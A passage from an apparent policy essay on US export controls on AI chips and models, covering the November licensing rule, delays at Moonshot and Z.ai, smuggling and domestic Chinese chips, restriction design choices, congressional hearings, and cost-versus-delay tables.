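A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where Commerce sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. Commerce also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter limits on chips.

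Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects to take twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had hoped to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, by the end of the year, but the rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

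If Moonshot's forecast is right, the company would be six months behind its old schedule after one year and twelve months behind after two. That is a large D, but the forecast assumes a complete loss of access, and Commerce may grant some licences. Moonshot also has a reason to exaggerate the harm, because the rule is open for comment until 19 January.

Z.ai's delay has more than one cause. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, and a rule that took effect on the 19th can hardly explain why training was already behind. One source blamed better American safeguards against distillation for part of the delay. Those safeguards slow a rival down while leaving the model on sale to everyone else, so they should cause little loss of sales or trust.

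The November rule may also cost the United States little while chips are scarce, because other customers want the same computers. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. The rental price of an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7% from the end of October to late November, to $7.19 an hour. This suggests the rule freed some capacity, although a single month's price change could have other causes.

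### Ways round the shortage

Chinese developers can respond to export controls on chips by training models more cheaply, smuggling chips or using Chinese-made ones. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint, because better methods get more out of the same hardware. It cites DeepSeek's cheap models as an example, but accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power.

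Better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. By a rough calculation, a developer with half the computing power it would otherwise have reaches that level about eight months late, and one with a quarter of it about sixteen months late. Training keeps getting more efficient, so a shortage of chips delays a dangerous ability but does not prevent it. American developers can use the same methods, so more efficient training alone does not close the gap.

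A unilateral restriction could narrow the gap if scarcity makes Chinese developers better than their competitors at saving computing power. Z.ai claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4, released on 23 November with 750 billion parameters, match models about three or four times its size. Independent tests would show whether that holds for the hardest tasks.

Smuggling adds to the supply of chips, and Chatham House describes it as reportedly widespread, with traders in third countries serving Chinese buyers. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require companies to verify that chips stay where they are authorised to be. Smuggled chips are probably less useful for training a frontier model than for smaller jobs, because frontier training requires many thousands of chips in one place and technical support to keep them running.

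Developers can also make up for weak chips by using more of them. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a think-tank review of the controls from 2022 to 2024, finds that this method, though very inefficient, worked better than US officials expected. Officials also underestimated Chinese manufacturing. The controls were meant to stop Chinese production of chips at 14 to 16 nanometres or below, but in 2023 SMIC made a 7-nanometre processor for a Huawei phone.

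Chinese suppliers have since taken about half of their home market for AI chips, but Moonshot apparently cannot rely on them yet. The company plans to approach Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training, according to a summary of Reuters reporting in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said computing capacity inside China could not make up the shortfall. Moonshot has also tried to rent more computing power in Europe, but the November rule applies there too.

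If Moonshot does learn to train on Chinese chips, the rule will have sped up the switch from American to Chinese chips that Washington most wants to prevent. The delay would come in 2027, but the rule could help Chinese chipmakers for many years.

Graylin and Rosenwasser believe this has already happened. They point out that the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during three years of chip controls, and suggest that the controls may have caused this by pushing China towards cheap, open models. The controls did not stop Chinese progress, but the narrowing isn't enough to show that they sped it up, because Chinese developers might have caught up sooner with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips.

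### Which designs provoke less of a response?

Two restrictions that deny an adversary the same thing can provoke very different responses from everyone else.

| Design | Response it makes less likely | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Exemptions for allies | Allies pay for alternatives | The adversary may get access through an ally |
| Published criteria | Customers leave in case they are next | Sellers design products to fall just below the limit |
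| Notice period | Customers switch in a hurry and stay away | The target stocks up |
| End date | The target or an ally builds a replacement | The target waits |
| Limits on certain capabilities only | Ordinary users move to a rival | Filters may fail |

Exempting allies can make a restriction worthwhile. In the failing example, where rivals gain five months, suppose that two-thirds of the monthly cost comes from allied countries. Exempting them cuts c from 3 to 1 and the total cost from 68 to 56, which is low enough to make the restriction worthwhile. But if leaks through allies reduce the delay from six months to less than 5.6, the restriction is no longer worthwhile.

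Neither the June order nor the November rule exempted allied companies as a group. The November rule even listed Singapore, a US partner on AI supply chains, as one of five countries with a high risk of diversion.

Published criteria help customers judge whether a restriction could affect them. Since January 2026, exporters have known roughly what they must show to sell H200-class chips to China, including enough supply for American customers, independent testing in the United States and checks on who will use the chips, even remotely, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. But precise limits are easier to evade. CSIS found that early rules relied too much on how fast chips could exchange data, which manufacturers could understate or adjust after a sale.

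How much notice to give depends on what the target could do with it. Chinese chipmakers bought large numbers of foreign machines when they expected tighter controls. If the restriction covers a dangerous model, even a week's notice could give the target enough time to find software flaws or collect answers for distillation. A rented data centre is different because the customer has to give the computers back. The 90-day period in the November rule gives operators time to find new clients, though a Chinese developer could use those months to finish part of a training run.

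An end date makes building a replacement less attractive. In the earlier backup example, building a model from scratch cost 300, and the model was worth 70 in a full year of cut-off. If a restriction can last no more than three months, then even if one came every year, the backup would be worth at most 17.5 a year, or 175 in total, so it would not be worth building. An end date has this effect only if other governments believe it, so it would have to be set by a law that does not let officials simply extend it.

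A limit on certain capabilities keeps c low because most customers never need those capabilities. Anthropic did something similar when it sold Fable 5 with strong safeguards and kept Mythos 5 for selected partners. However, someone may get round the safeguards, as happened before the June order, and stricter safeguards also block more requests that are harmless.

Chatham House recommends combining several limits, including thresholds for the computing power used in training, restrictions on what users can ask a model and at what scale, and identity checks for cloud customers. An adversary would find it much harder to get round all three than any one of them. But countries have to cooperate for this to work, because otherwise users can go wherever the checks are weakest.

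### What officials and critics say

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the June order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. Other departments did not formally review the order, and Kessler said the law did not require them to.

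Kessler also saw the order as a warning. When a Democratic congressman asked how the government could get the next laboratory to cooperate with voluntary testing, Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-5.6 at the government's request suggests that the warning had some effect. If the warning leads developers to fix dangerous flaws before release, the order has a benefit that the delay condition leaves out. But foreign customers heard the same warning, and they have no say in whether the developer cooperates.

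Members of both parties were unhappy with the process. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation meant more national security. The bureau wanted to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. The extra money could affect D, because a badly enforced rule delays the target less.

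*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the government's process was wrong even if its technical case was sound. Rasser proposes a permanent agency, set up by law, to test security claims about frontier models, with emergency powers proportionate to the risk. Allied governments could eventually recognise each other's reviews. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) says that until Congress acts, American developers have to expect that the government can suspend their flagship products with little warning.

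Graylin and Rosenwasser want to keep American models open to the world and regulate them at home. They cite the Japanese laboratory Sakana AI, which soon after the June order advertised a new model as free from the risk of export controls. Sakana could not have built the model in response to the order in so short a time, so the example is weak evidence that restrictions lead foreign firms to develop their own models. But the advertisement suggests that the order reduced trust in American developers somewhat, even in a close ally. Froman similarly expects that some countries may choose "AI sovereignty over serfdom" and accept worse models.

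Critics disagree even about who should control the newest rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued it, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that before, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

Rasser's proposal fits the case for restricting better than the June process or open access does. A government may need to act within hours, and an agency with emergency powers could do that. Details of a particular flaw may have to stay secret because they would help attackers, but keeping the general criteria secret does not lengthen the delay and gives every foreign customer a reason to worry.

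### A short delay or lasting denial

The balance between costs and delay also changes with time. Suppose a restriction delays the target for eight months, until it can get an equally good model elsewhere. Each month of restriction costs 3, as before, and every five months of restriction bring rivals' work forward by one month.

| Length of restriction (months) | Delay (months) | Value of delay | Total cost | Net gain |
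|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 10 | +10 |
| 8 | 8 | 80 | 40 | +40 |
| 12 | 8 | 80 | 60 | +20 |
| 16 | 8 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 24 | 8 | 80 | 120 | −40 |

A restriction should last only until its target finds an equally capable model. After that, it only does harm. If the gap closes in four months instead of eight, the restriction should end after four months, and it does net harm if it lasts more than eight. In June, Hsiao (2026) reported in *US AI restrictions face scrutiny as Chinese models gain ground* that Z.ai was catching up with American companies in cybersecurity models, so restrictions on these models may have to be short.

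Restrictions have worked over the long term when one country dominated the technology. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, gives the example of nuclear energy in the 1970s, when the United States dominated the commercial industry and used that position to keep Taiwan and South Korea from developing their own nuclear facilities. Both also relied on the United States for their defence, which gave them another reason to comply. China does not rely on the United States for its defence, and it already has its own frontier developers.

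Chip controls are more likely to last than controls on a finished model, because a developer needs more chips for every new generation. If the November rule did double Moonshot's release interval, the company would fall another six months behind its old schedule every year. At the costs in the table, the rule would break even however long it lasted. If chips are scarce and other customers take them, cutting the rule's monthly cost from 3 to 1, its benefits exceed its costs for as long as Chinese chipmakers cannot replace the chips Moonshot now rents abroad.
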